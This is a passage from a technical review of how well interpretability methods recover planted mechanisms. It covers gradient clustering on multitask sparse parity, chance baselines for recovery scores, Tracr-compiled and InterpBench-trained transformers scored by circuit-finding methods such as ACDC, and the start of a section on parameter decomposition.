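and the planted slope is −s = −(α + 1), or −1.4 for α = 0.4. If a method's groups correspond to the subtasks, their sizes should have a similar slope. This is the kind of slope that Michaud and colleagues estimated from QDG's clusters.

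A matching slope is weak evidence of recovery, because sorting groups by size discards which group corresponds to which skill. In the twelve-example case, the method's sorted group sizes are 6, 3 and 3, close to the true sizes of 6, 4 and 2, but its largest group is a mixture of B and C, not skill A. Random groups of 6, 4 and 2 would match the true sizes exactly, and their ARI would be 0 on average.

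A better test first matches groups to skills and then compares their frequencies. Of the twelve examples, A has 6 but its matched group has 3, and B has 4 but its matched group has 6. The remaining group of 3 is matched to C, though it contains none of C's examples.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso plant features with frequencies from about 40% down to 0.05% and compare the average number of features active per input, 34, with the average number of active SAE units. The two averages could match even if every feature's frequency were wrong.

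### What would chance score?

The ARI's correction for chance depends on what counts as a random grouping. The standard version shuffles examples among groups of fixed sizes. In *The Impact of Random Models on Clustering Similarity*, Gates and Ahn (2017) object that this often doesn't fit the clustering method. For example, k-means, a common clustering algorithm, fixes the number of groups but not their sizes. Gates and Ahn derive versions of the ARI for other random baselines and show that the choice of baseline can change which method scores better.

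For the twelve examples, the standard version gives 0.41. Comparing with random groupings into three groups of any size gives 0.42, and comparing with all possible groupings gives 0.33. Treating the true grouping as a random draw too lowers the last figure to 0.05, but this makes little sense when the designer fixed that grouping in advance. Gates and Ahn recommend keeping the true grouping fixed in such cases.

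Cosine similarity is not corrected for chance, and its chance level depends on the number of dimensions. One of the networks that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed represents five features in two dimensions, and in one run they allowed 20 components. Twenty random directions in a plane would, on average, include one within about 9 degrees of any planted direction. That gives a mean max cosine similarity of about 0.98, so even a score that high would mean little on that network. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark has 16,384 planted directions in 768 dimensions, and a planted direction's similarity to its closest neighbour averages only about 0.15, so a high score there is much harder to get by luck.

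Running the method on an untrained network with random weights, which has learned none of the planted skills, can control for cues in the data that random groups and directions don't control for. Control bits are one such cue. The gradient on a weight applied to a control bit is zero whenever that bit is 0, so the gradients of two examples of the same subtask have something in common even before training. If a gradient-based method scores 0.6 on the trained network and 0.5 on the untrained one, most of its success comes from the format of the input.

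A supervised baseline also helps in judging recovery scores. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained classifiers on the true labels for the 4,096 most frequent planted features and got an average F1 of 0.97. The best SAE reached about 0.88, so it failed to extract some of the information present in the activations.

### Giving the method part of the answer

Researchers can raise a method's score without improving the method if they use their knowledge of the planted skills to choose its settings. The most obvious example is the number of groups. If a researcher asks for three groups because there are three planted skills, the correct count in the twelve-example case is not evidence that the method can find the number of skills.

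Trying many different numbers of clusters and reporting the best score has a similar effect. Romano and colleagues also warn that certain measures tend to favour groupings with many clusters when used to pick the grouping most similar to the truth.

Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition requires the user to specify in advance how many components should be active per input. Bushnaq and colleagues note that this number is usually unknown outside toy models, and that the method recovered the planted mechanisms only for a narrow range of settings. Their own, later method replaces the number with a penalty on using many components.

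The penalty still needs tuning. On a network with 100 input features, too small a penalty led to several components for one feature, while too large a penalty split up a mechanism that should have stayed whole. Bushnaq and colleagues could recognise the "just right" setting in between partly because they knew the network had 100 features. The large penalty also increased the reconstruction error, which a researcher could notice on any network. Too small a penalty would be harder to notice on an unknown network, where several components for one feature might be correct.

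They also used the known answer after training. Their method returns small pieces, each confined to one weight matrix, and someone has to group these into full mechanisms. The right grouping was easy to see in the toy networks, but they acknowledge that larger networks will need an algorithm for this step. Their direction scores therefore measure how well the method recovers the pieces, not whether it can group them.

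Researchers can limit this kind of help by reporting results for a range of settings, as Gupta and colleagues do with the ROC curve. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also trained SAEs at sparsity levels from 15 to 45 active units per input, with five random seeds at each level. The F1 of 0.88 is the highest of those results, so even this figure depends on using the answer to pick the best level.

A stricter test would be to tune the method on one set of planted skills, freeze the settings, and score it on a network with a different number of skills and different frequencies. This is closer to how researchers would have to use the method on a language model.

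## Does clustering gradients recover the planted parity skills?

The published test shows only partial recovery. Michaud and colleagues, who devised QDG for language models, also ran it on a network trained on multitask sparse parity, where a control bit selects one of many small parity problems. Gradients from the same subtask were more alike on average than gradients from different subtasks. But the cluster sizes didn't follow the planted frequencies, and they don't report how many subtasks QDG found.

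### How QDG works

1. Choose examples that the network already predicts well. If it hasn't learned an example's skill, there is no mechanism to find.
2. For each example, compute the gradient of the loss on that example alone. The network in the parity test has about 300,000 weights, so each gradient is a list of about 300,000 numbers.
3. Divide each gradient by its length, so that only its direction counts.
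4. Take the dot product of every pair of gradients. This gives their cosine similarity c, which can fall to −1 for gradients that point in opposite directions.
5. Convert c to angular similarity, 1 − arccos(c)/π, which runs from 0 to 1.
6. Give the table of similarities to a spectral clustering algorithm, along with the number of clusters it should return.

Spectral clustering treats the examples as nodes in a network, with their similarities as connection strengths. It computes the leading eigenvectors of a rescaled version of the similarity table, which capture the strongest patterns of connection. Each example's entries in those eigenvectors become its coordinates, and k-means uses the coordinates to sort the examples into the requested number of groups.

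Perpendicular gradients have an angular similarity of 0.5, so even unrelated examples are connected, which makes small groups hard to detect. Suppose examples of the same subtask have a cosine similarity of 0.2, which converts to an angular similarity of 0.56, and all other pairs are at 0.5. Each example's extra similarity to the rest of its subtask then adds up to about 0.6 in a subtask with 10 examples and about 220 in one with 3,450. The leading eigenvectors will pick out the large subtask long before the small one.

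### When similar gradients point to a shared mechanism

QDG assumes that if a network uses the same module for two predictions, the gradients for those predictions are similar on that module's weights. Michaud and colleagues call gradient similarity a crude proxy for similarity of mechanism.

In a network with one hidden layer, the gradient on the weight from an input bit to a neuron is zero unless the bit is 1 and the neuron is active. Two gradients therefore overlap on these weights only where both inputs have a 1 and the same neurons are active. With 100 random task bits, two inputs have about 25 ones in common, and a shared control bit raises that only to 26. Most of the difference between same-subtask and different-subtask pairs must therefore come from which neurons are active. The direct effect of the control bits on the clustering is probably smaller than one might fear. Clustering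 gradients from an untrained network would test this, but Michaud and colleagues don't describe such a run.

Active neurons are an imperfect guide to skills. Two subtasks with overlapping bits may use some of the same neurons, which makes their gradients similar even though the parities differ. A ReLU network can also use different neurons for different inputs of a single subtask, which makes the gradients within that subtask dissimilar.

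The label causes a more serious problem on parity. Let f be the network's score for the answer 1 minus its score for the answer 0. The gradient of the loss on one example is

g = (p − y) × (gradient of f)

where p is the probability that the network gives to the answer 1, and y is the label. Dividing g by its length removes the size of p − y but keeps its sign, which is negative when the label is 1 and positive when it is 0. For inputs made of zeros and ones and a single hidden ReLU layer, the gradients of f for any two examples never have a negative dot product, because each weight contributes a product of two non-negative numbers or a squared weight. Two examples with the same label therefore have a cosine similarity of at least 0, and two examples with opposite labels have a cosine similarity of at most 0, whatever their subtasks.

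So by this measure, an odd and an even example of one subtask are never more similar than two examples of unrelated subtasks that share a label. QDG should therefore tend to split each subtask in two. The average similarity within a subtask can still be higher than the average between subtasks, because odd and even inputs often activate different neurons, which keeps the negative similarities close to zero. Michaud and colleagues don't report whether the clusters split by label. The problem should be milder in a language model because it chooses among thousands of tokens, so two different correct answers don't push the weights in exactly opposite directions.

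Gradients also appear to have failed to group one familiar mechanism, copying from earlier in the text. Before applying QDG to a Pythia model, Michaud and colleagues removed examples that the model could solve by copying, partly because early experiments suggested that QDG had trouble clustering them together.

### The test on 500 planted subtasks

For the parity test, Michaud and colleagues trained an MLP with one hidden layer of 500 neurons on 500 subtasks, using the task settings from their main experiment. They sampled 10,000 examples on which the network's loss was close to zero, drawn at the planted frequencies, and used the gradients of all the weights. For language models, they left out the weights that read in and write out tokens because those might reflect the input and output more than the computation in between.

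Sorting the table of similarities by the known subtask showed clearly higher similarity within subtasks than between them. This is encouraging, but it doesn't test the clustering, because the sort used the known answer. A method could find higher average similarity within subtasks and still put most examples in the wrong group.

The other result does use the clusters. They ran the clustering with many numbers of clusters, plotted cluster size against rank for each, and measured the slope of the envelope of the curves. The slope was about −1.1, while the planted slope is −1.4. At a slope of −1.4, the largest group is about 630 times the size of the hundredth largest, but at −1.1 it is only about 160 times the size.

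A flatter slope means the large clusters are too small, the small ones are too large, or both. Either splitting the most common subtasks or merging rare ones would have this effect, and we can't tell from the slope alone which happened. Splitting every subtask evenly in two, as the labels might do, would leave the slope unchanged.

It also doesn't show how many subtasks QDG recovered. The text gives no adjusted Rand index, purity or other measure of agreement between clusters and subtasks, although the designers knew the correct subtask of every example. The experiment is therefore not evidence that QDG found the 500 skills, or that it failed to find them.

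### Too few examples of most skills

Even a perfect clustering method couldn't have found all 500 skills in this sample. With frequencies proportional to i^−1.4, the number of examples to expect from the subtask of rank i is about 3,450 / i^1.4:

| Rank of subtask | Expected examples out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3,450 |
| 10 | 137 |
| 65 | 10 |
| 100 | 5.5 |
| 337 | 1 |
| 500 | 0.6 |

Only about 65 subtasks have an expected count of ten or more, and about 160 have an expected count below one, so which of those rare subtasks appear is a matter of chance. On average, about 120 of the 500 subtasks would be missing from the sample and another 120 would appear exactly once, leaving about 260 with the two or more examples needed to form a group. If the network had failed to learn some of the rare subtasks, the near-zero loss requirement would have removed those too.

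The shortage also affects the choice of cluster number. Only about 380 of the 500 planted skills are present, so a method that returned 500 clusters to match the number planted would have to split skills at least 120 times. The shortage also makes the tail of the size curve unreliable, since the rarest groups have one or two members and their order is mostly luck. Michaud and colleagues don't state the range of ranks they used to measure the parity slope.

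A larger sample would help, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the sample size. To expect ten examples of the rarest subtask, we would need about 174,000 examples and about 300 times as many similarities. Drawing 20 examples of every subtask would take less computation and keep the total at 10,000. We could no longer measure the slope, because all groups would have the same size, but every skill would have a fair chance of forming a cluster, and the adjusted Rand index would no longer depend mostly on the most common subtask. Sampling this way requires knowing the list of skills, which is one advantage of a testbed.

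### Simulating the clustering error

To see how much of the error in the slope comes from the clustering step, Michaud and colleagues replaced the gradients with artificial points. They created 1,000 subtasks and gave subtask i about 1000/i^s points, where s is the planted exponent. Each subtask has a centre drawn at random from a d-dimensional Gaussian distribution, and each of its points is that centre plus Gaussian noise of size σ.

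They tried d = 30, 100 and 1,000, and σ = 0, 0.5 and 2.0, with s = 1 and with 100, 200 or 500 clusters. The curves for d = 1,000 and σ = 2.0 looked most like those from the language model, including a sag in the middle and a sudden drop at the end. They then kept d and σ at these values and varied the planted exponent s from 0.8 to 1.5. The slope of the envelope rose and fell with s, but estimates of s from the slope were off by around 0.2. They concluded that their estimate for language models was uncertain by at least that much.

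Although the noise is twice as large as the spread of the centres, simply comparing two points would usually show whether they belong to the same subtask. Two points from the same subtask have an average cosine similarity of 1/(1 + 2²) = 0.2, while two from different subtasks average 0, with a typical deviation of about 0.03. Much of the error therefore probably comes from the clustering step. In the runs with s = 1, the largest number of clusters was 500 for 1,000 planted subtasks, so the algorithm had to merge at least half of the subtasks with others. Half of them also had just one point.

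The simulated gradients are also easier to cluster than those of a real network. Each simulated subtask's gradients form a single compact cloud around their own random direction. In a trained network, subtasks can share neurons, and on parity the label can reverse a gradient. Michaud and colleagues chose d and σ because the resulting curves resembled those of a language model, but that resemblance doesn't show that the gradients have the same structure. On the one network where they knew the true frequencies, the slope was off by 0.3, more than we would expect from the simulation.

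### Later methods that use gradients or loss curves

Later work on parity has mostly studied skills without trying to discover them. Nam and colleagues measured each skill by correlating the network's output with the known parity functions, and Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark pruned for tasks they had named in advance. Three newer discovery methods drop the assumption that each example uses only one skill, but the papers that introduced them don't report their scores on multitask sparse parity.

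The test most similar to a planted one is in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025), which introduced a method called POLCA. POLCA tracks how each example's loss changes during training, separates that change into contributions from particular directions in weight space, and clusters examples by the resulting curves. The researchers tested it on addition, which involves two known kinds of skill: handling each digit position and carrying. Clustering the ordinary loss curves substantially recovered the digit positions but not carrying. With POLCA, the first two directions gave two nearly pure clusters, one for the thousands digit and one for carrying in any position.

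Ordinary loss curves failed on carrying, which suggests that they would be a poor cue on multitask sparse parity too. When a network learns a parity subtask depends largely on how frequent the subtask is. In one run on 64 two-bit parities, described in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, the rank correlation between frequency and learning time was −0.80. Two subtasks of similar frequency would have similar loss curves even if they used different bits.

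That paper also introduces its own discovery method. At a series of points during training, it measures how much each weight update helps each prediction, then explains the resulting table with a small set of factors. A prediction can belong to several factors at once. However, the researchers used parity only to study learning order, and applied the discovery method to a transformer that turns digits into English number names. Restricting the factors to yes-or-no membership and positive contributions makes them easier to read, but the 13 factors found explained only 45% to 53% of the variation (in squared error) in each layer, compared with 75% to 79% for an unrestricted decomposition of the same size. The researchers had no planted list of factors to compare with, and they say that it remains to be checked whether the factors are stable from one training run to another.

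Rosser (2026), in *Gradient Atoms*, replaces clustering with sparse dictionary learning, which describes each gradient as a sum of a few directions from a learned list. Rosser rescales the gradients first, arguing that a few directions to which the loss is very sensitive would otherwise dominate the comparison. QDG has no such step. On 5,000 training examples for a version of Google's open language model Gemma-3 4B, the method produced 500 directions. Rosser measured each direction's coherence, the average cosine similarity between the original gradients of the examples that use it most. Only 5 directions scored above 0.5 and 43 above 0.1, and Rosser describes most of the rest as noise or overly broad mixtures.

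Coherence measures how well the gradients in a group agree, which doesn't establish that the group is a skill. Three of Rosser's 50 most coherent directions concern grammar correction and five concern code generation, and these might be separate skills or fragments of the same two. Coherence didn't predict usefulness either. The direction for bulleted lists had a coherence of only 0.10, but adding it to the weights raised the share of answers with bullets from 33% to 94%, the largest increase among the five directions Rosser tried.

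The compositional version of the parity task could test these methods directly, because its composite examples use several subtasks at once and the designer knows which ones.

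## How are known algorithms built into transformers, and do circuit-finding methods recover them?

In multitask sparse parity, the designer chooses the skills but not which neurons implement them. To control the location as well, researchers either compile an algorithm into a transformer's weights or train a transformer until its parts behave like the steps of the algorithm. Both methods usually start from a program written in RASP, a small programming language.

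### A programming language for transformers

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing), a programming language in which each operation corresponds to something a transformer layer can do. A program starts with two sequences, the input tokens and their positions (0, 1, 2 and so on), and builds new sequences of the same length from them.

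An elementwise operation computes each entry of a new sequence from the entries at the same position, for example by checking whether the token there is "x". An MLP layer can do this, since it also treats each position separately.

Two operations, `select` and `aggregate`, move information between positions and together correspond to an attention head. `select` applies a yes-or-no test to every pair of positions and records the results in a grid, much like an attention pattern. For each position, `aggregate` then averages a sequence's values over the selected positions. If every position selects itself and all earlier positions, aggregating 10, 20, 30 gives 10, 15, 20.

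RASP leaves out things that a transformer can't do. A program can't loop for a number of steps that depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Whether one position selects another can depend only on the values at those two positions.

Weiss and colleagues could work out from a program how many layers and heads a transformer would need, but they didn't produce the weights. They trained transformers of the predicted sizes on eight tasks, and the best network reached at least 99.5% accuracy on seven of them. The trained networks didn't always use the program's algorithm. For counting how often each token occurs, the learned attention closely matched the program's. The sorting program needs two layers, but networks with only one still averaged 99% accuracy. Their attention was fairly uniform, which suggests that they counted the tokens and wrote out the sorted list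 from the counts, whereas the program compares tokens and moves each one to its place.

On three of the harder tasks, including sorting, Weiss and colleagues then added a loss term that rewarded attention patterns matching the program's. The networks reached over 99% accuracy, with patterns similar to the program's. A transformer can therefore implement a human-written algorithm, but ordinary training may produce a different one.

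### From three lines of code to weights

Tracr, the compiler that Lindner and colleagues built, goes the rest of the way from a RASP program to weights. Their running example computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For the input x, a, c, x, the correct output is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. The program has three lines:

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
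frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line marks each "x" with a 1 and every other token with a 0, which gives 1, 0, 0, 1. The second makes each position select itself and all earlier positions. The third averages the ones and zeros over the selected positions.

Tracr compiles a program in six steps:

1. It represents the program as a graph that runs from the tokens and positions to the output.
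2. It lists the values that each variable can take. The list is finite because the user fixes the vocabulary and the maximum input length in advance.
3. It turns each operation into a component, using a library of hand-designed blocks. Elementwise operations become MLPs, and each select-aggregate pair becomes an attention head.
4. It assigns the components to layers so that each one comes after the components it depends on.
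5. It gives every variable its own directions in the residual stream.
6. It writes out the weight matrices.

For the running-fraction program, the residual stream holds 14 numbers at each position. Twelve of them describe the input: which token it is, where it is, and a constant 1. The other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. Tracr's transformers alternate attention and MLP layers and always begin with attention, so this one has four layers, two of which do nothing:

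| Layer | What it reads | What it writes |
|---|---|---|
| First attention layer | nothing | nothing |
| First MLP layer | the token | `is_x` |
| Second attention layer | the positions and `is_x` | `frac_prevs` |
| Second MLP layer | nothing | nothing |

The working attention head scores each token 100 if it is at or before the current position and 0 if it is later. Softmax then exponentiates the scores and rescales them to add up to 1, so the gap of 100 leaves practically no weight on later tokens. At the third token of the example, x, a and c each get a weight of 1/3. Their `is_x` values are 1, 0 and 0, so the head writes 1/3 into the direction for `frac_prevs`.

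Softmax weights always add up to 1, but a RASP program may let a position select nothing. Tracr therefore puts a marker at the start of every input and gives it a score of 50 in heads where this can happen. The marker receives the attention only if the position has selected nothing else.

The ground truth for this network is a circuit with five connections:

- from the tokens to the first MLP
- from the first MLP to the head's values (the information that the head averages)
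- from the positions to the head's queries (what each position looks for)
- from the positions to the head's keys (what each position is matched on)
- from the head to the output

Conmy and colleagues tested circuit-finding methods on this network and list 10 edges in its circuit, using a finer graph with separate nodes for a head's queries, keys and values. Even here, someone has to decide what belongs in the circuit. The weights also connect the start marker to the head, but every token selects at least itself, so this connection has practically no effect on real tokens. A designer working from the program would leave it out, while one working from the weights might include it.

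In another example from Lindner and colleagues, a network sorts a list that has no duplicates. For each token, a head and an MLP count the smaller tokens, which gives the token's place in the sorted list. The head attends equally to the start marker and the w smaller tokens, so the marker gets a weight of 1/(1 + w), which the MLP converts into w. A second head then moves each token to its place.

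### What ACDC and its rivals recovered

Conmy and colleagues tested three methods on the running-fraction network and on a compiled network that reverses a list, whose true circuit has 15 edges in their graph.

ACDC ablates connections one at a time, starting at the output and working backwards. If the output changes by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC permanently removes the connection before testing the next one. The order of testing can affect the result, because each test runs on a network without the connections already removed.

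The two competing methods both use gradients. Subnetwork Probing (SP) learns which components to keep by gradient descent, with a penalty for keeping many. Head Importance Score for Pruning (HISP) uses the gradient to estimate how much each component matters and keeps the highest-ranked ones. Both methods select components rather than connections, so Conmy and colleagues counted a connection as selected if a method kept the components at both ends.

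They varied the threshold or penalty of each method and computed the AUC for edges, once with values from another input as the replacement and once with zeros:

| Method | Running fraction, value from another input | Running fraction, zero | List reversal, value from another input | List reversal, zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| SP | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
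| HISP | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

With zeros, ACDC recovered both circuits exactly, at any threshold above zero. With values from other inputs, it was no better than HISP on one network and clearly worse on the other. (The main text of the paper claims that ACDC did best on list reversal, which doesn't match these scores.)

The AUCs near 0.2 are below chance, but they may mean that a method found few of the true edges, not that it ranked wrong edges above them. Conmy and colleagues joined the points on each ROC curve in the most pessimistic way, so a method that produced a single circuit with a fifth of the true edges and no wrong ones would have an AUC of 0.2.

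Replacing an activation with its value on another input can miss a connection that carries the same information on every input, such as one that carries token positions. Conmy and colleagues recovered none of the components that depend only on position until they randomised the position information in the replacement inputs. The same problem would affect the start marker and the constant 1, but they don't report how much of the remaining error comes from such cases. They conclude more generally that all the methods are very sensitive to the choice of replacement inputs.

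Overwriting with zeros works so well here because an unused part of a compiled network already outputs exactly zero. The overwrite changes nothing, so even a tiny threshold separates the unused connections from the used ones. The perfect score is a useful check on the algorithm and its code, but most parts of a trained network output something, whether or not it matters for the task.

On language models, unlike on the two compiled networks, ACDC did better when ablating with values from other inputs than with zeros. Conmy and colleagues scored it against three circuits that people had found by hand, including the one GPT-2 Small uses for indirect object identification (IOI). In this task, the model has to finish a sentence like "When Mary and John went shopping, John gave the bag to" with the name that appears only once. ACDC's AUC on IOI was 0.87 with values from other inputs and 0.54 with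 zeros. On the other two circuits, using zeros lowered the AUC from 0.85 to 0.70 and from 0.98 to 0.91. The hand-found circuits may contain errors, but a researcher who had tuned ACDC on the compiled networks would have picked zeros and got worse agreement on all three language-model tasks.

### Why compiled networks can mislead

Gupta and colleagues have this kind of problem in mind when they argue against tuning methods on compiled networks, which consist mostly of zeros. Lindner and colleagues add that every variable in these networks lies along its own coordinate axis, so one can understand the network just by looking at its activations. A tool might do well by exploiting this, and they recommend treating success on compiled models as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation". They also note that a good method might fail on compiled models because it relies on properties that only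 real models have.

RASP also limits what can be compiled. Its attention patterns are all-or-nothing, and its programs return definite answers, whereas circuits in language models often just make some words more likely and others less likely.

Lindner and colleagues tried to make the networks more realistic by compressing them. They trained a single matrix to project the residual stream into fewer dimensions and froze all other weights. The loss penalized differences from the original network's final output and from the output of each of its layers. The running-fraction network worked about as well with 6 dimensions as with its original 14. In a version with 8 dimensions, the directions the task needs, which represent the token "x", `is_x` and `frac_prevs`, stayed mostly separate. The directions for the other tokens disappeared, and those for the positions overlapped. This is superposition,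 as in the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, but in a transformer whose algorithm has several steps.

Compression can also change the algorithm. The compressed sorting network was almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's. Lindner and colleagues traced the difference to the variable that holds each token's target position. The compiled network has a separate direction for every possible position, while the compressed one appears to store the position as a single number. The compiler's description therefore no longer exactly matched the compressed network, even though training could change only one matrix and the loss penalised any departure from the original at every layer.

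Gupta and colleagues point out another shortcoming. Compression acts on the residual stream, so heads and MLPs that were entirely zero stay that way.

### Training a network to follow a program

Their alternative, InterpBench, is the collection of transformers that they trained to follow known programs. The training method, strict interchange intervention training (SIIT), adds swaps in the idle parts, which carry no step of the program, to the swaps of ordinary interchange intervention training. It uses three losses:

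L_interchange = Loss( program on b with V taken from s, network on b with Π(V) taken from s )

L_strict = Loss( y, network on b with U taken from s )

L_behaviour = Loss( y, network on b )

The two inputs are b and s, and y is the correct output for b. V is one of the program's variables, Π(V) is the part of the network assigned to it, and U is a part with no assigned role. "Taken from s" means that the part's activation comes from a run on s while the rest of the network runs on b. The loss is cross-entropy for categorical outputs and squared error for numerical ones.

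When the running-fraction program runs on b = x, a, c, x, it averages the `is_x` values 1, 0, 0, 1 and outputs 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. If we swap in the `is_x` values from s = a, x, x, c, it averages 0, 1, 1, 0 instead and outputs 0, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2. The interchange loss trains the network to give this second output when the activation of the MLP assigned to `is_x` comes from s. The strictness loss trains it to keep the original output when the activation of an idle head is swapped. The behaviour loss covers ordinary runs without swaps.

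To check whether the strictness loss was necessary, Gupta and colleagues trained the same networks without it. Swapping the activation of an idle part changed the output in many of these networks, but such swaps almost never did so in networks trained with the loss.

The compiled Tracr network serves as the program, and its heads and MLPs are the variables. The trained network has up to four heads per layer, but Tracr usually needs only one or two, so some heads have no role. Each working head in the compiled network is matched to a randomly chosen head in the same layer of the trained one. Gupta and colleagues trained on 20,000 to 120,000 random inputs per task, usually for one to eight hours on a single graphics processor.

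InterpBench now contains 86 networks. Gupta and colleagues evaluated circuit-finding methods on 16 of them and later added 69 more. These 85 networks come from RASP programs. The researchers took 59 of the programs from TracrBench, a 2024 collection that Hannes Thurnherr and Jérémy Scheurer produced with help from language models, and generated the rest with GPT-4. The remaining network follows a simplified version of the IOI circuit found in GPT-2 Small. It detects a repeated name, passes on that information, and raises the probability of every name except the repeated one. MIB, a 2025 benchmark of interpretability methods, uses InterpBench alongside pretrained language models.

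For the later networks, Gupta and colleagues added the three losses together instead of updating the weights separately for each, which made training more stable. They also swapped several idle parts at once, choosing each with a probability of one half. This discourages backup behaviour, in which swapping either of two idle parts alone changes nothing because the other makes up for it.

Many of the programs are simple. More than half of the 59 from TracrBench apply a fixed function to each number separately, such as cubing it or taking its sine. At least six of the 16 in the evaluation also handle each token on its own, for example by checking whether a word has an odd number of letters. Tracr merges consecutive elementwise operations, so the whole circuit for such a program is probably a single MLP. Finding that MLP means picking one part out of a small network, which is much less than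 tracing an algorithm with several steps.

### Are these networks realistic, and is the answer key right?

Gupta and colleagues compared their networks with ones trained in the ordinary way on the same tasks. For the running-fraction task, they measured the KL divergence of the weight distribution in one MLP layer from the ordinary network's, which would be 0 if the two were identical. It was 6.87 for the compiled network and 0.16 for the SIIT network.

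They also checked whether ACDC, a circuit-finding method, behaves the same way on these networks as on ordinary ones. They ran it at many thresholds, ablated everything it rejected, and measured the network's remaining accuracy. Averaged over five tasks, the correlation with the ordinary network's accuracies was 0.80 for SIIT networks and 0.57 for compiled ones. ACDC also tended to find the circuit more easily in compiled networks.

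These checks don't show that the networks resemble a language model, and one comparison suggests that they differ in an important way. In GPT-2 Small, swapping the activation of a head in the hand-found IOI circuit changed the output in only 2.8% of cases on average, against 0.9% for heads outside it. Some heads outside the circuit had more effect than some inside it. In the InterpBench network for the same task, swapping a part of the circuit typically changed the output in more than 85% of cases, and swapping an idle part almost never did. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the real circuit in GPT-2 Small may be spread over more components and contain redundancy. The comparison supports their point that hand-found circuits are a poor standard for judging circuit-finding methods, but it also suggests that InterpBench's circuits are easier to find than natural ones.

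The answer key also has a problem. Swapping idle parts one at a time has almost no effect, so the key seems right by the standard that training enforced. But when Gupta and colleagues ran a harder test, replacing all the idle parts at once with their average activations, accuracy fell below 90% in 9 of the 16 networks. The running-fraction network did worst, with no outputs within 0.05 of the correct value and only 84% within 0.25, although the correct values all lie between 0 and 1.

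Gupta and colleagues note that ablating many parts at once can push any network into states it never normally reaches. Backup behaviour is another possible cause, since the 16 networks came from the first version of the training, which swapped only one idle part at a time. Either way, the known circuit on its own doesn't reproduce these networks' behaviour, so it would lose points on a faithfulness score that uses this kind of ablation, even though it is the correct answer.

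### How the methods ranked

Gupta and colleagues ran five methods on the 16 networks and compared their AUCs for edges. Three were ACDC, SP, and a version of SP that selects connections directly. The fourth, edge attribution patching (EAP), uses gradients to score all the connections at once, which takes much less compute than testing them one by one. A single gradient can poorly predict the effect of a large change in an activation, so the fifth method, EAP with integrated gradients, averages gradients taken at several points along that change (ten in this test).

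They report a p-value for each pair of methods and an effect size, which is the probability that one method's score on a randomly chosen network beats the other's. An effect size of 0.5 means no difference, and they count anything above 0.71 as large.

| ACDC compared with | p-value | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.00006 | 0.91 |
| SP | 0.0004 | 0.74 |
| SP on connections | 0.03 | 0.54 |
| EAP with integrated gradients | 0.10 | 0.56 |

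ACDC clearly beat plain EAP and the original SP. Gupta and colleagues also conclude that it is "substantially better" than SP applied to connections, but the effect size of 0.54 doesn't support this, as it is below the level they call small. The p-value seems to be low because the test compares the methods network by network, so a method that is slightly ahead on most networks can pass it. In practice, the three best methods are about equally good. On the task of checking whether a word's length is odd or even, every method except plain EAP beat ACDC.

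The benchmark separated methods that earlier tests couldn't. In Conmy and colleagues' evaluation, SP had done about as well as ACDC overall. But part of the new gap may come from the way Gupta and colleagues made the networks. They found that the gradients were very small, possibly because they had trained every network until it gave the right output on all the swaps. SP and plain EAP both depend on gradients, so they may have been at a disadvantage they wouldn't have on a language model. The ranking could therefore reverse on networks trained differently, much as the ranking of ablation types did between compiled networks and GPT-2.

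### One program, and the method knows which

Gupta and colleagues describe InterpBench as a worst-case test, arguing that a method that can't find the circuit in such a small network won't give faithful results on a large one. The argument works for the task these methods perform, locating the parts responsible for a behaviour that someone has already named. ACDC, for example, needs one set of prompts that show the behaviour and another set that don't.

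The argument doesn't carry over to unsupervised discovery, because all inputs to any given network among the 16 call for the same algorithm. If we ran QDG on the running-fraction network, the correct answer would be a single cluster, and a method that always returned one cluster would be right for all 16 networks. Supervised and unsupervised methods also barely differ here, since a general sample of a network's inputs is also a sample of its one task.

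Researchers could still use an unsupervised method to try to divide the algorithm into its steps. In the running-fraction network, it should find one component that marks each "x" and another that takes the average. Gupta and colleagues left sparse autoencoders out of their evaluation because the networks have so few features, and they suggest that future work build networks with many circuits.

Compiling several programs into one Tracr network wouldn't be enough on its own to test a discovery method, because Tracr gives each variable its own directions in the residual stream. A method could separate the programs by checking which coordinates are nonzero. Compressing the network would force the programs to share directions, but could also change the algorithms, as happened with sorting.

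A set of trained networks released as *polysemantic benchmarks* comes closest to what an unsupervised test needs. Its designers used SIIT to train networks in which several known circuits share one MLP and use it for different tasks. Each circuit could still use its own group of neurons within the MLP, so single neurons may not serve several tasks. The designers hoped for shared neurons but acknowledged that there might not be any, and they proposed testing sparse autoencoders on the networks as a next step.

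## Do parameter-decomposition methods recover planted mechanisms?

On small networks, parameter-decomposition methods mostly recover planted mechanisms, at least when each mechanism reads from a single direction. These methods split a network's weights into a sum of components. Researchers have tested them on networks in which dozens of planted mechanisms share the same weights, whereas each InterpBench network runs a single program. The first method, from January 2025, found nearly all the planted directions but shrank them and needed careful tuning. A method published five months later fixed most of these problems. The right answer is harder to establish for mechanisms that involve many directions, and in a network with deliberately duplicated mechanisms, a decomposition missed many of the duplicates.

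### Why a weight column counts as a mechanism

The standard test network is Elhage and colleagues' toy model of superposition, which compresses and reconstructs a list of features x, most of them zero on any one input:

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The matrix W compresses the features into a smaller hidden vector, and Wᵀ, the same matrix with its rows and columns swapped, expands it back to the original size. The constants in b are called biases. With five features and two hidden dimensions, W has two rows and five columns. Column c is the direction that represents feature c in the hidden plane. After training on sparse features, the five columns often point to the corners of a regular pentagon.

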